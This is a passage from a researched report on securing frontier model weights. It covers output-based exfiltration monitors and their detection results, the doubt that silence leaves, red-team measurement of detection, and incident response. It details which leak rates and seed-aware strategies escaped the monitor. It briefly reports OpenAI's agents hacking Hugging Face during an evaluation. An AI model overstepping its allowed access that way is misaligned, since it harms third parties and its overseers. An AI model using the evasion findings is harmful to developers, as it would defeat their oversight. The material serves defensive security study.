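Even at the lower rate, a developer who sounded the alarm at the first flagged token would almost certainly have a false alarm within 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open how to combine the flags, since a thief might spread a leak over many users or concentrate it on one machine. Without a rule for this, a developer can't say when a patient thief would be caught.

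*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) supplies such a rule. The rule checks each whole answer for a mismatch that is hard to explain by rounding. Counting answers with any mismatch would be nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers have one, depending on the model. The monitor therefore also measures how close the two leading tokens were. It runs seven tests at once, ranging from "any mismatch" to "a mismatch where one token was clearly ahead".

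Before monitoring begins, the developer measures how often honest answers trigger each test and takes a cautious upper estimate, q. Each test starts with an evidence score of 1. After every answer, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer triggered the test and 0 if it didn't. The number λ works like the size of a bet that something is wrong. The monitor sets it from earlier answers only, and bets nothing unless those answers have triggered the test more often than q.

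Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 10% and λ is 5. An answer that triggers the test multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If the server is honest and triggers the test 10% of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a leak raises the trigger rate to 50%, the score typically grows by about two thirds with each answer and passes 200 after about 11 answers.

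The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long they play. The same mathematics limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that q is too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, whether the developer watches for a day or for ten years. This limit does not cover the chance of missing a real leak.

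### What the monitor caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models with two kinds of simulated leak. In the first, the attacker doesn't know the seed, so can't tell which token the verification server expects. In the second, the attacker knows the seed and can keep the leak closer to the differences that rounding already produces. For each model and setting, they drew 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers.

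| Model | Honest tokens that don't match | Attacker without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Attacker with the seed: share of streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0% at 0.0069 bits per token, 46% at 0.0182, 100% at 0.0357 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 6% at 0.0103, 100% at 0.0258 and 0.0474 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% at 0.0068, 0.0165 and 0.0304 |
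| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0% at 0.0096 and 0.0238, 2% at 0.0464 |

The monitor caught every leak by an attacker without the seed and never raised a false alarm on honest answers. These attackers also leaked faster, at 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, which probably accounts for some of the difference. All 1,000 streams in each setting reuse the same 250 answers, so a 100% result doesn't measure how often the monitor would catch leaks in a new deployment.

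When the attacker had the seed, detection depended heavily on how noisy the model was. The monitor caught every leak from Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token but none from Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.0304, because the second model's honest answers already contain more suspicious-looking mismatches. The two noisy models are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Tiny rounding differences might change which parts a model uses, but four models are too few to establish that this causes the noise.

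An inference server normally needs the seed to choose its tokens, so a thief who controls the server should have it too. Unless the developer has moved this step to a separate, protected system, its safety case should rely on the weaker results in the last column. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume the seed stays secret once a server is fully compromised.

The simulated leaks work only if the service returns the probabilities of the leading tokens along with its answers. A developer can block these leaks by withholding the probabilities, as Anthropic's standard interface does, but a thief could still leak the weights more slowly through the answers alone.

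Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier method of Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token the method put in its most serious category. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest streams and in none of the streams from an attacker without the seed. This is a fair result for that alarm rule, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues added the rule themselves, and the result doesn't refute the limit on how much data accepted tokens can carry.

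### How long would an uncaught leak take?

The rates that escaped the monitor are very low, so the next step is to work out whether anyone could steal a model that way. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, put the compression available to a thief at up to 16-fold, which would leave 5 × 10¹¹ bits. At 0.03 bits per token, about the highest rate that went uncaught on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the thief needs

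5 × 10¹¹ / 0.03 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens.

The time this takes depends on how many tokens pass through the compromised machines.

| Tokens per day through compromised machines | Time to leak the whole model |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 17 days |
| 100 billion | 5½ months |
| 10 billion | 4½ years |
| 1 billion | 46 years |

An undetected leak with the same rate per token could be an emergency for a developer whose whole service is compromised, but nearly irrelevant for one who has lost control of a few servers. A safety case that gives a rate in bits per token therefore has to specify how much traffic the rate applies to.

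These times also assume that the thief can collect every answer. Answers go to the users who asked for them, so the thief would need to control the accounts or intercept the traffic. If the thief can collect answers from only 0.2% of users, which is Brown and colleagues' ceiling, and a trillion tokens a day are spread evenly over all users, the theft takes about 23 years even with every server compromised. Limits on accounts and checks on answers therefore work well together.

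A leak that escapes notice for 250 answers may be caught later. At this rate, 250 answers of 500 tokens each carry less than half a kilobyte of stolen data, and stealing the whole model would take about 33 billion answers. If the leak makes suspicious mismatches even slightly more common than q, the evidence will eventually build up, but otherwise the monitor may never detect the leak.

How low the developer can set q depends partly on how many honest answers it has measured. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 for this step. Under their formula, q is 5.6% even for a test that none of those 125 answers triggered, so that test would almost certainly miss a leak that triggers it in 4% of answers. If the developer measured 100,000 honest answers and none triggered the test, q would fall to about 0.007%. A large developer could easily collect that many, so it might catch leaks that the experiment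 missed. More data wouldn't help where the model really is noisy, and the experiment doesn't show how many leaks were missed for that reason.

A developer with many machines can monitor them together or separately. If it pools all the answers and only one server in 1,000 is compromised, answers from the other servers will obscure the evidence. If it runs 1,000 separate monitors, each with a small chance of a false alarm, it should expect several false alarms over time. It can correct for this by raising each monitor's alarm threshold from 200 to 200,000. Because the evidence multiplies from one answer to the next, reaching the higher threshold takes only about 2.3 times as many answers.

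These checks don't protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key, so the size of the model no longer slows the theft.

### Assumptions that a safety case would inherit

A developer who cites inference verification in a safety case has to defend several further claims, most importantly that the thief hasn't also compromised the verification server. That server should be easier to protect than the inference servers because it doesn't have to be fast and needs to send out little more than a verdict. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that separate teams could run several verification servers independently. Petrie and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*,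 propose a related check for parties that don't trust each other's hardware, but so far they have only planned a prototype.

The log must be trustworthy as well. If a thief can send out answers that never reach the log, or alter the entries, the verification server will check the wrong text and find nothing. The thief must also be unable to predict which answers the developer will check.

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were when the developer calibrated the check on honest answers. Commercial services change often, and each recalibration adds up to a 1% chance of a false alarm, so a developer who recalibrates ten times in a year could face a total chance of up to 10%. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Rinberg, Karvonen and their colleagues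 suggest ways to check answers produced this way but haven't tested them.

The developer also has to calibrate the monitor while the server is clean. If an intruder is already leaking data, the monitor will treat the leak as normal. Since spies often go unnoticed for months, the developer needs some evidence that the server was clean during calibration, such as a fresh installation of trusted software.

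Finally, the check covers only theft through the text of the answers. Like an egress limit, it can't detect a copy that leaves by another route. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the thief can't signal in other ways, such as through the timing of answers. Their experiments tested only text from models with at most 32 billion weights, whereas many services now send images and speech too.

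## What does the absence of an alarm prove?

A theft of model weights might trip a limit on outgoing data, a check on the model's answers or an alert about an unusual login, but it might also trip nothing. A developer whose alarms haven't gone off therefore can't conclude that nobody else has the weights. How much the lack of an alarm should reassure the developer depends on how likely a theft was in the first place, how likely a theft would have been to raise an alarm, and how much time has passed.

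### The probability of theft given silence

Let q be the probability, before anyone looks at the alarms, that someone has stolen the weights, and let d be the probability that a theft would have raised an alarm. Leaving false alarms aside, there are two ways to hear nothing. Someone may have stolen the weights unnoticed, with probability q(1 − d), or nobody may have stolen them, with probability 1 − q. The probability of theft given silence is the share that unnoticed theft makes up of the total:

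P(stolen | silence) = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

With an illustrative q of 5%, the results are:

| Chance that a theft raises an alarm (d) | Probability of theft given silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |

Silence multiplies the odds of theft by 1 − d. When d is zero, as in silent invalidation, the odds don't change, so silence is no evidence against theft. A developer who wants silence to cut the odds tenfold has to show that it would catch nine thefts in ten. In the earlier example of a thief hiding compressed weights in text answers, d was only about 17%, so silence would lower a 5% suspicion of theft to 4.2%.

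Outsiders have even less evidence, because they hear of a theft only if the developer notices it and someone then discloses it. If each step has a 50% chance, d is 25% for the public, and the absence of any publicly known theft lowers the probability of a theft only from 5% to 3.8%.

There is no record of thefts from which to estimate q. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest estimating such probabilities by polling 50 instances of a language model over several rounds until their answers converge. They tested this on eight doubts about a safety case for cyber misuse. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but seven of the eight came out between 62% and 73%, even though they covered matters as different as biased evaluators and undisclosed attacks. The method seems better at producing consistent answers than at separating likely doubts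 from unlikely ones, so its estimate of q would be unreliable.

### How the doubt changes over time

The formula treats theft as something that either happened or didn't by a certain date. In practice a theft may happen at any time, and the developer may discover it later. Suppose thefts happen at a rate of λ per year, and the developer discovers a past theft at a constant rate of μ per year. Let p be the probability that an unnoticed theft has happened, given that the developer has discovered none so far.

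Each further quiet day changes p in two ways. Someone may steal the weights that day, which raises p at a rate of λ(1 − p) per year. The day's silence is also mild evidence against an older theft, since the developer had another chance to discover one, and this lowers p at a rate of μp(1 − p). Together,

rate of change of p = (1 − p)(λ − μp).

If μ is greater than λ, p rises from zero and levels off at λ/μ, the value at which λ = μp. With λ at 0.05, or one theft every 20 years on average, the limit is 5% when μ is 1 and 50% when μ is 0.1. If μ is no greater than λ, p rises towards 100%.

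In this model p never falls. A developer therefore has the most reason to believe its weights are secret on the day it finishes training them, and it has less reason after five years without an alarm than after one.

A constant μ is probably too generous, because most of the chances to notice a theft come while the data is moving. At the extreme, the developer notices a theft during the transfer with probability d and never discovers it later. Unnoticed thefts then accumulate at a rate of λ(1 − d), and after t years of silence

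p = 1 − e^(−λ(1 − d)t).

The table compares the two models, with λ at 0.05 throughout.

| Years of silence | Constant discovery, μ = 1 | Constant discovery, μ = 0.1 | Only during transfer, d = 0.5 | Only during transfer, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 18% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 28% | 22% | 4.9% |
| Eventual limit | 5% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A criminal who sells copies probably belongs in the first column, since customers talk, while an intelligence service that tells nobody belongs in one of the last two. The limits matter less than they seem to, because p can take decades to approach them. Over the few years a safety case has to hold, good detection during the transfer keeps the doubt small, though it still grows every year.

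### Why a periodic test doesn't help

Engineers have a similar problem with safety equipment. A valve that should close in an emergency may have rusted open without anyone noticing, because nobody has needed it to close. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, covers such "dangerous undetected" failures. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that such a failure may stay hidden until the next emergency or test. Operators therefore test the equipment at fixed intervals.

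If hidden failures happen at a rate of λ_DU and the interval between tests is T, the chance of a failure in one interval is about λ_DU × T. On average the failure then stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability that the equipment isn't working is therefore about

λ_DU × T / 2.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses this formula, assuming that repairs are quick. At a failure rate of 0.05 a year, the average is 2.5% with yearly tests and about 0.2% with monthly tests.

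The formula also assumes that every test finds every hidden fault, which Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call "overly optimistic for many applications". Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, from a maker of industrial control systems, gives a version for imperfect tests. If C is the share of hidden failures that a test can find and L is the equipment's lifetime, the average becomes

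½ × C × λ_DU × T + ½ × (1 − C) × λ_DU × L.

With yearly tests that find 70% of failures, and a ten-year life, this comes to 9.25%. Failures that no test can find account for 7.5 percentage points of that, and testing more often doesn't reduce them.

For weight theft, C is zero because no examination of a file can prove that nobody has copied it, whereas an engineer can test the valve by ordering it to close and watching it. T therefore drops out of the formula, and the doubt depends only on how long the weights have existed.

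A repair can't undo the theft either. Replacing a valve resets the probability of a hidden failure to zero, but rebuilding a compromised server with trusted software removes the intruder and not the stolen copy. If the developer trains a new model, the probability that its weights have been stolen starts at zero, since nobody can steal weights before they exist, but the thief still has the old ones.

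Nuclear plants have another check that AI developers lack. Their operators periodically measure how much plutonium or enriched uranium they hold and compare it with their records:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If it measures only 88, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Measurement errors can hide a small theft, but a theft always leaves less material behind. Model weights can be stolen by copying them, so a developer that counts its copies after a theft finds as many as before.

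The nearest equivalent is to account for movements instead of stock. A developer could try to match every read of the weights to an approval, and all outgoing data to a customer's request or some other known purpose. However, a nuclear operator that doubts a result can measure its stock again, while a developer can't go back and measure a transfer it failed to record.

### Measuring the chance of detection

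Since a developer can't test whether its weights are still secret, it has to test whether it would have noticed a theft. If a red team stages thefts of dummy data, the share that security staff notice is an estimate of d.

The most relevant published example comes from the US Department of the Interior, whose inspector general (OIG) put fake personal records in a cloud system that the department classed as a high-value asset. Interior Department OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024) describes how testers imitated a sophisticated thief for a week, running more than 100 tests and taking more than a gigabyte of the fake data while they watched the department's logs and incident records. The software meant to keep data from leaving the system blocked none of the tests, and no analyst recognised any of them as an attack.

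In an earlier evaluation, which began in October 2020, the Interior Department's OIG simulated attacks on the department's public-facing systems, and the department detected them and responded as agreed. A value of d therefore applies only to the route tested. A developer that reliably catches intruders at its website can't use that result for weights copied out through a cloud provider.

It also can't rely on another organisation's result. The US cybersecurity agency CISA tested two critical infrastructure operators at the same time, in an exercise it reported in August 2026. The test methods were nearly identical, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). One security team isolated affected machines within minutes, while the other organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it, according to Paganini's *CISA Red Team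 Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026). The testers still took full control of both networks, so a high d doesn't mean that the thief fails.

Testing whether an organisation detects intruders is also more informative than relying on its reputation for good security. CISA (2023) described an organisation with mature security that noticed nothing throughout an assessment, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. In another exercise, CISA tested a large federal agency without notice and went undetected for the whole first phase, about five months. A bug in the testers' own software sent out 8 gigabytes in one afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't flag it. At that rate, the 3.6-terabyte model in Brown and colleagues' example, compressed 32-fold, could be sent out in about 14 afternoons.

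These were government bodies and utilities, and a leading AI developer may well do better, but the public evidence about one isn't encouraging. The main part of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began on 8 July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI didn't connect this major attack with its own evaluation until 20 July, 12 days later, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It realised its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring, and the systems involved weren't necessarily the ones that guard its weights.

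A handful of staged thefts can't establish a high d. If the security staff catch all of n independent attempts, the developer can be 95% confident only that d is at least

0.05^(1/n).

Catching ten attempts out of ten supports a d of at least 74%. Supporting 90% takes 29 catches without a miss, and 99% takes 299. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. The Interior Department's failures were not independent, because the same missing controls explain all of them, so they are closer to one clear result than to 100 separate ones.

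Seeded test transfers are a cheaper way to get many results, possibly hundreds a year. Software sends small marked files out of the protected network at random times and in various disguises, and the developer counts how many the staff flag. The tests would also show quickly if a software update had broken an alarm. However, they cover only the last step of a theft, because the test files are already in a place from which they can be sent out. A real thief has to break in first and might be caught doing so.

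In an independent log review, a second team searches the same records for what the alarms missed, without seeing what the first team found. If the first team finds 20 suspicious events, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the first team found two thirds of the second team's events. If the first team also found two thirds of all events, there were about 30, and about 5 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because an event that is hard for one team to spot tends to be hard for the other. The second team needs more than one kind of log. In the five-month exercise, the agency could work out the full extent of the break-in only by combining records from individual machines, the internal network, outgoing traffic and logins.

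### Attackers who are better than the testers

All these methods measure how well the developer detects the people who run the tests. The most capable states can spend years on an operation, plant a spy or corrupt a supplier, which a hired red team usually can't do.

Suppose half of the earlier 5% prior comes from thieves no better than the testers, whom the developer catches 90% of the time, and half from a state that it catches 10% of the time. The overall d is then 50%, and the probability of theft given silence is 2.6%, five times the 0.5% calculated from the test results alone. The state now accounts for 90% of that probability, up from half. Continued silence shifts the remaining probability further toward the thieves the developer is worst at detecting.

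CISA notes that audits rarely cover attack paths between organisations, because different parties own the networks and legal agreements get in the way. A developer whose weights sit in a partner's data centre may therefore have routes to them that nobody has tested. The safety case has no measured d for an untested route, and an average over the tested routes would hide that gap.

### Recording the doubt in the safety case

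Safety engineers call a fact or doubt that would undermine a claim a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, and the claim that the weights are secret is open to all of them:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a copy of the weights turning up for sale.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a week in which the logging system was down.
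- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. "There was no alarm, so there was no theft" has such a flaw whenever d is below 1.

A developer that waits for a rebutting defeater may never get one, because a stolen copy that is kept private never turns up. Someone who looks for the other two kinds can find them at any time. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic search, including a "countercase", which is an argument for the opposite of the safety case's main claim. A countercase about weights would include a capable thief, a route that avoids the alarms and a reason why nobody has noticed. The developer would then have to find evidence against each part. Having seen no sign of theft wouldn't count, because that is also what the developer would expect to see if the countercase were true.

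Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to take part in this search, because people who build a safety case are motivated to believe it. They also show how little room there is for doubt in a safety case. One small fragment had seven parts that all had to be true, so 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part. If the secrecy of the weights were one of seven such parts and we had 2.6% doubt about it, our doubts about the other six could total only 2.4 percentage points, or 0.4 each. If we had 5% doubt about the weights, there would be no room for doubt about the other six.

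A doubt that nobody can resolve still has to be written down, or the next reviewer won't know about it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. It states who raised the doubt and why, which part of the system it affects, what risk remains after any countermeasures, and what should trigger a new review. The triggers are the hardest part to write for an unnoticed theft, because the theft itself can't be one. The card has to list events that change the probability that it happened or the chance of noticing it, such as a staged theft that goes undetected, a gap in the logs or an intruder elsewhere in the company.

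### Is there an indicator for secrecy?

A safety case is supposed to stay up to date throughout a system's life. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise advanced AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for "continuous assurance cases", which link each claim to its evidence and assumptions so that evidence from operation can strengthen or overturn the claim. This works only if the assumptions are written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point because the framework acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but didn't spell them out.

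UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, and the claim is false if the measurement crosses a set threshold. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a claim can also be false when the measurement hasn't crossed the threshold. The standard also requires leading indicators, which warn of harm before it happens, rather than only lagging ones, which count harm already done.

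Several measurements could serve for weights, but a theft can leave every one of them looking normal.

| Possible indicator | What a bad reading would suggest | How it could look fine after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts discovered | Someone has a copy | Nobody noticed |
| Share of staged thefts caught | Detection is weak | The thief is better than the testers |
| Share of time that monitoring was running | There were periods with little chance of detection | The thief used a route with no monitoring |
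| Outgoing data that staff can't explain | Someone may be moving the weights | The thief hid the data in ordinary answers |
| Reads of the weights without an approval | Someone has had unauthorised access | The thief was an insider with an approval |

Only the number of discovered thefts bears directly on whether the weights are still secret, and it rises only after someone discovers a theft, so a careful thief can keep it at zero. The share of staged thefts caught and the running time of the monitors bear on a different claim, that the developer would probably notice a theft. Developers should state that claim separately in their safety cases because they can test it.

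Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check the other indicators. One tracks accidents that happened without any warning, which would show that the warning signs were badly chosen. This works for cars because the manufacturer can usually find out when one of its cars crashes. If someone used a stolen model in a cyberattack, investigators might never learn which model it was, and the developer would have no accident to compare with its indicators.

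A developer can track the probability p itself. *CUBICS* (2026), which covers machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, notes that monitors usually report only whether a limit has been broken, not how confident anyone should be. For weights, the developer could recalculate p every month from the time elapsed, the latest test results and any gaps in monitoring, and treat the claim of secrecy as expired once p passes a set threshold, even if nothing has happened. If detection is possible only during the transfer, λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 2%, the claim lasts about four years with d at 0.9 and about ten months with d at 0.5.

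The weak point of this calculation is λ. Staged thefts can improve the estimate of d, but they don't show how often real thieves try or succeed. If the true rate of theft were 0.25 a year instead of 0.05, the four years would shrink to about ten months, and the developer's own indicators would look the same either way.

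## What should happen when a theft is suspected or confirmed?

A developer that suspects its weights are being stolen must act before it can confirm the theft, because the transfer can finish while staff are still investigating. It therefore needs a plan, written in advance, that covers what triggers a response, how to contain the theft, how to determine what was taken, what to do about the safety case, whom to tell, and what to change for the next models.

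No leading developer appears to have published a plan for responding to a suspected or confirmed theft of its model weights. The new security controls Anthropic described in 2025 include blocking outgoing traffic when its systems detect unusual bandwidth use, but none of them deals with a copy that has already been stolen. Government exercises such as CISA's measure whether staff notice and contain an intruder, but not what they do afterward.

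### Why stolen weights are unlike a stolen password

Companies usually replace a stolen password or access key. A key works only while some system accepts it, so the thief's copy stops working when the developer cancels the key. This is partly why Anthropic could contain the misuse of an access key in April 2026 within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Stolen weights work without any system that the developer controls, so the developer cannot revoke the thief's ability to use them. A response can at most stop a partial copy from becoming a complete one, keep the thief from taking more, and warn people who might be harmed.

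Replacing a stolen key may not be enough if the key decrypts stored weights. Suppose an intruder copied an encrypted backup last year and steals the key today. The developer can re-encrypt its own backups with a new key, but the old key still opens the intruder's copy. If the developer can't rule out that someone took an encrypted copy while the key was in use, it should treat the weights as stolen.

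### Trigger and containment

The plan should list the events that trigger it, so that nobody has to argue for starting it when one occurs. The list should include alarms from an egress limit or from inference verification, unapproved reads of the weights, and tips from outside. Tips matter because many victims learn of a break-in from someone else. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, tells companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report them.

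Once the plan has started, staff must decide whether to interrupt the suspicious traffic immediately or investigate first. Suppose a theft takes T days and the alarm is equally likely to come at any point during it. If staff investigate for t days before they block anything, the chance that the thief finishes in the meantime is

t / T,

or 100% if t is longer than T. In Brown and colleagues' estimates, a thief needed 188 days to hide a compressed model in text answers, so a one-day investigation carries a risk of only 0.5%. The same theft took four days when each user also received an image, which raises the risk to 25%. With voice as well it took four hours, and only an automatic block would be fast enough.

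The developer may not have to close the whole service. It can disconnect the suspicious servers, freeze planned transfers between data centres and stop sending images and voice. In Brown and colleagues' example, going back to text alone would lengthen the theft from four days to 188. Staff should also save the logs and memory of the affected machines before rebuilding them, because rebuilding destroys evidence they will need next.

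Security teams sometimes prefer to watch an intruder quietly, because a sudden block alerts the intruder, who may then erase logs or switch to another route. Watching can be sensible when the intruder has already taken a complete copy or is far from gaining access to the weights. During a transfer it is not worth the risk, because nothing the team learns by watching can bring the copy back.

### Working out what left

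Investigators need to establish which model and version the thief took, and how much of it. The version matters because developers often keep one without safety training for their own tests, and a thief who takes that version has no refusals to remove. If employees need approval to open the weights, as they do at Anthropic, comparing the logged accesses with the approved ones can help investigators work out what the thief took.

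The outgoing data that staff can't explain sets an upper limit on how much left over the network. If U is the total since the earliest date on which the intruder could have got in, M is the size of the model and k is how many times smaller the thief could make it, the largest share of a copy that could have left is

U × k / M.

Suppose 20 gigabytes of outbound data are unexplained and the model takes up 3.6 terabytes. Those 20 gigabytes would be 0.6% of an uncompressed copy, 18% of a copy compressed 32-fold and 89% of one compressed 160-fold. An investigator could therefore conclude from the same logs that almost none of the model left or that almost all of it did, depending on the assumed compression. Nobody has shown that a frontier model stays useful at 160-fold compression, but the developer should at least record which compression ratio it assumed.

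The limit also fails if the logs are incomplete. Copying the weights to a portable drive adds nothing to U, and a developer that keeps logs for 90 days can't calculate U for an intruder who arrived 400 days ago. A developer with incomplete logs has no upper limit on what was taken and should assume the intruder could have taken a full copy.

### At what level of suspicion are the weights gone?

Investigations like this will often end without proof, so the developer has to choose a probability at which it treats the weights as gone. A safety case can stop holding at a surprisingly low one. In the first invented example in this account, the hosted model carried a 0.05% risk of catastrophe against a limit of 0.1%, and a stolen copy had a 10% chance of leading to one. The total exceeds the limit when the probability of theft is above

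(0.1% − 0.05%) / (10% − 0.05%) ≈ 0.5%.

Suppose the chance of a theft this year is 0.4%, which keeps the safety case just within its limit. Half of all thefts would set off the developer's monitor, and the monitor also has a 10% chance of a false alarm during the year. If it goes off, the probability that the alarm is real is about

0.2% / (0.2% + 10%) ≈ 2%.

The alarm is almost certainly false, but a 2% chance of theft is four times the maximum the safety case allows. The developer should suspend the safety case without waiting until a theft looks likely.

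What investigators find next can greatly change the probability that the alarm came from a real theft. If they discover a forged approval, which 60% of real thefts but only 1% of false alarms would involve, the probability rises to about 55%. If they instead find no traces in a search that would detect 90% of thefts, it falls to 0.2%. Adding the 0.2% chance of a separate theft that set off no alarm brings the total to 0.4%, and the developer can reinstate the safety case.

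Suspending a safety case on paper takes little effort, but other responses are more burdensome, so each response needs its own threshold. If a response has drawbacks valued at K and would prevent harm valued at L if the theft were real, it is worth taking when the probability of theft is above K / L. The figures in the table are invented.

| Response | Cost (K) | Harm prevented if the theft is real (L) | Worth taking above |
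|---|---|---|---|
| Block suspicious outgoing data for an hour | $1 million | $500 million | 0.2% |
| Warn the authorities in confidence | $1 million | $100 million | 1% |
| Rebuild servers and replace every key | $10 million | $200 million | 5% |
| Warn the public | $100 million | $400 million | 25% |
| Withdraw the hosted model for a month | $2 billion | $50 million | Never |

At a 2% probability of theft, this developer should block the data and warn the authorities. At 55%, it should also rebuild its servers and tell the public. It should never withdraw the model, because that would cost more than it would save even if the theft were certain.

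Delay reduces L, which changes these thresholds. Blocking outgoing data is very useful during the transfer but useless once the copy is complete. L is also lower if similar models are already publicly available. The European Commission drops its security requirements for any model less capable than one whose weights are public.

Officials who receive many false alarms may also start to ignore warnings, a harm that the table doesn't include. A developer can reduce this risk by giving its probability estimate with the warning. "We think there is a 2% chance that someone has our weights" is less likely to damage the developer's credibility than an unqualified alert that turns out to be wrong.

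### Who should decide?

A false alarm mainly hurts the developer, through lost revenue and embarrassment, while delay mostly hurts other people. If a company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from a theft, its own threshold for each response is ten times too high. In the table, it would warn the authorities at a 10% probability of theft instead of 1%, even if everyone acted honestly.

The European Commission's code only partly deals with this conflict of interest. It allows the executives who run research or products to also manage the response to serious incidents, so the people with the most revenue to lose would make the first decision. Under this arrangement, a different executive, such as a chief risk officer with no responsibility for research or products, monitors how they handle risk, and a board committee oversees it all.

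It would be better to split the decision by urgency and by how much harm a mistake would do. A security engineer on duty should be able to block a transfer without approval, since wrongly blocking one does little harm and an hour's delay may matter. The chief risk officer should decide when to treat the weights as stolen, using thresholds that the board agreed before any incident. Somebody outside the company should then decide whether the safety case still holds.

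Clymer and colleagues similarly recommended in their 2024 report that competent outside auditors keep investigating whether a safety case holds, and immediately revoke the developer's certification if evidence invalidates the case. Their examples are new jailbreaks and AI systems that learn dangerous things after deployment, but the recommendation suits theft at least as well.

It has two weaknesses in the case of theft. Auditors can act only on evidence they receive, so a developer would have to report alarms before knowing what caused them. Auditors would also have to accept that a 2% chance of theft can invalidate a safety case, although people usually mean something much stronger by "evidence of theft".

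Under the Commission's code, the developer itself judges whether the risk is acceptable. It must list in advance any foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update its report to the regulator if one of them occurs. A developer could list a probability of theft above 0.5% as one of those conditions. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must take appropriate measures, including withdrawing or recalling the model where necessary, and then assess the risk again. The Commission also has enforcement powers, including recalls, which began on 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

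### What would withdrawing the hosted model achieve?

Withdrawing the hosted model removes the risk from the service itself but doesn't affect the stolen copy, so it helps less the further the copy spreads. In the earlier invented example about novices, the hosted assistant's uplift was 40% of the limit, and it would be 240% if every novice could use a copy. If r is the chance that the copy reaches them, the expected uplift as a percentage of the limit is 40 + 200r with the service running and 240r without it. Withdrawal brings the total back within the limit only when r is between 30% and about 42%. Below that range the total is already acceptable, and above it the copy alone exceeds the limit.

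Withdrawing a stolen model from service can also do harm. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 to organisations that secure critical software. If someone stole the weights and Anthropic responded by closing the service, those organisations would lose the model while the thief kept it.

There are still good reasons to take a model offline for a while. If the thief is hiding the weights in the model's answers, closing the service stops the transfer. An intruder who could read the weights may also have altered them or the software that runs them, and customers shouldn't rely on the answers until the developer has restored a clean copy. The thief can also practise jailbreaks on the stolen copy without getting banned, then use them on customers whose AI agents run on the hosted model. The developer may need time to strengthen its filters against these attacks.

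### What the reporting rules require

California and New York have passed laws on reporting incidents at AI developers, and the Commission's code also has rules on this. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the Californian text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

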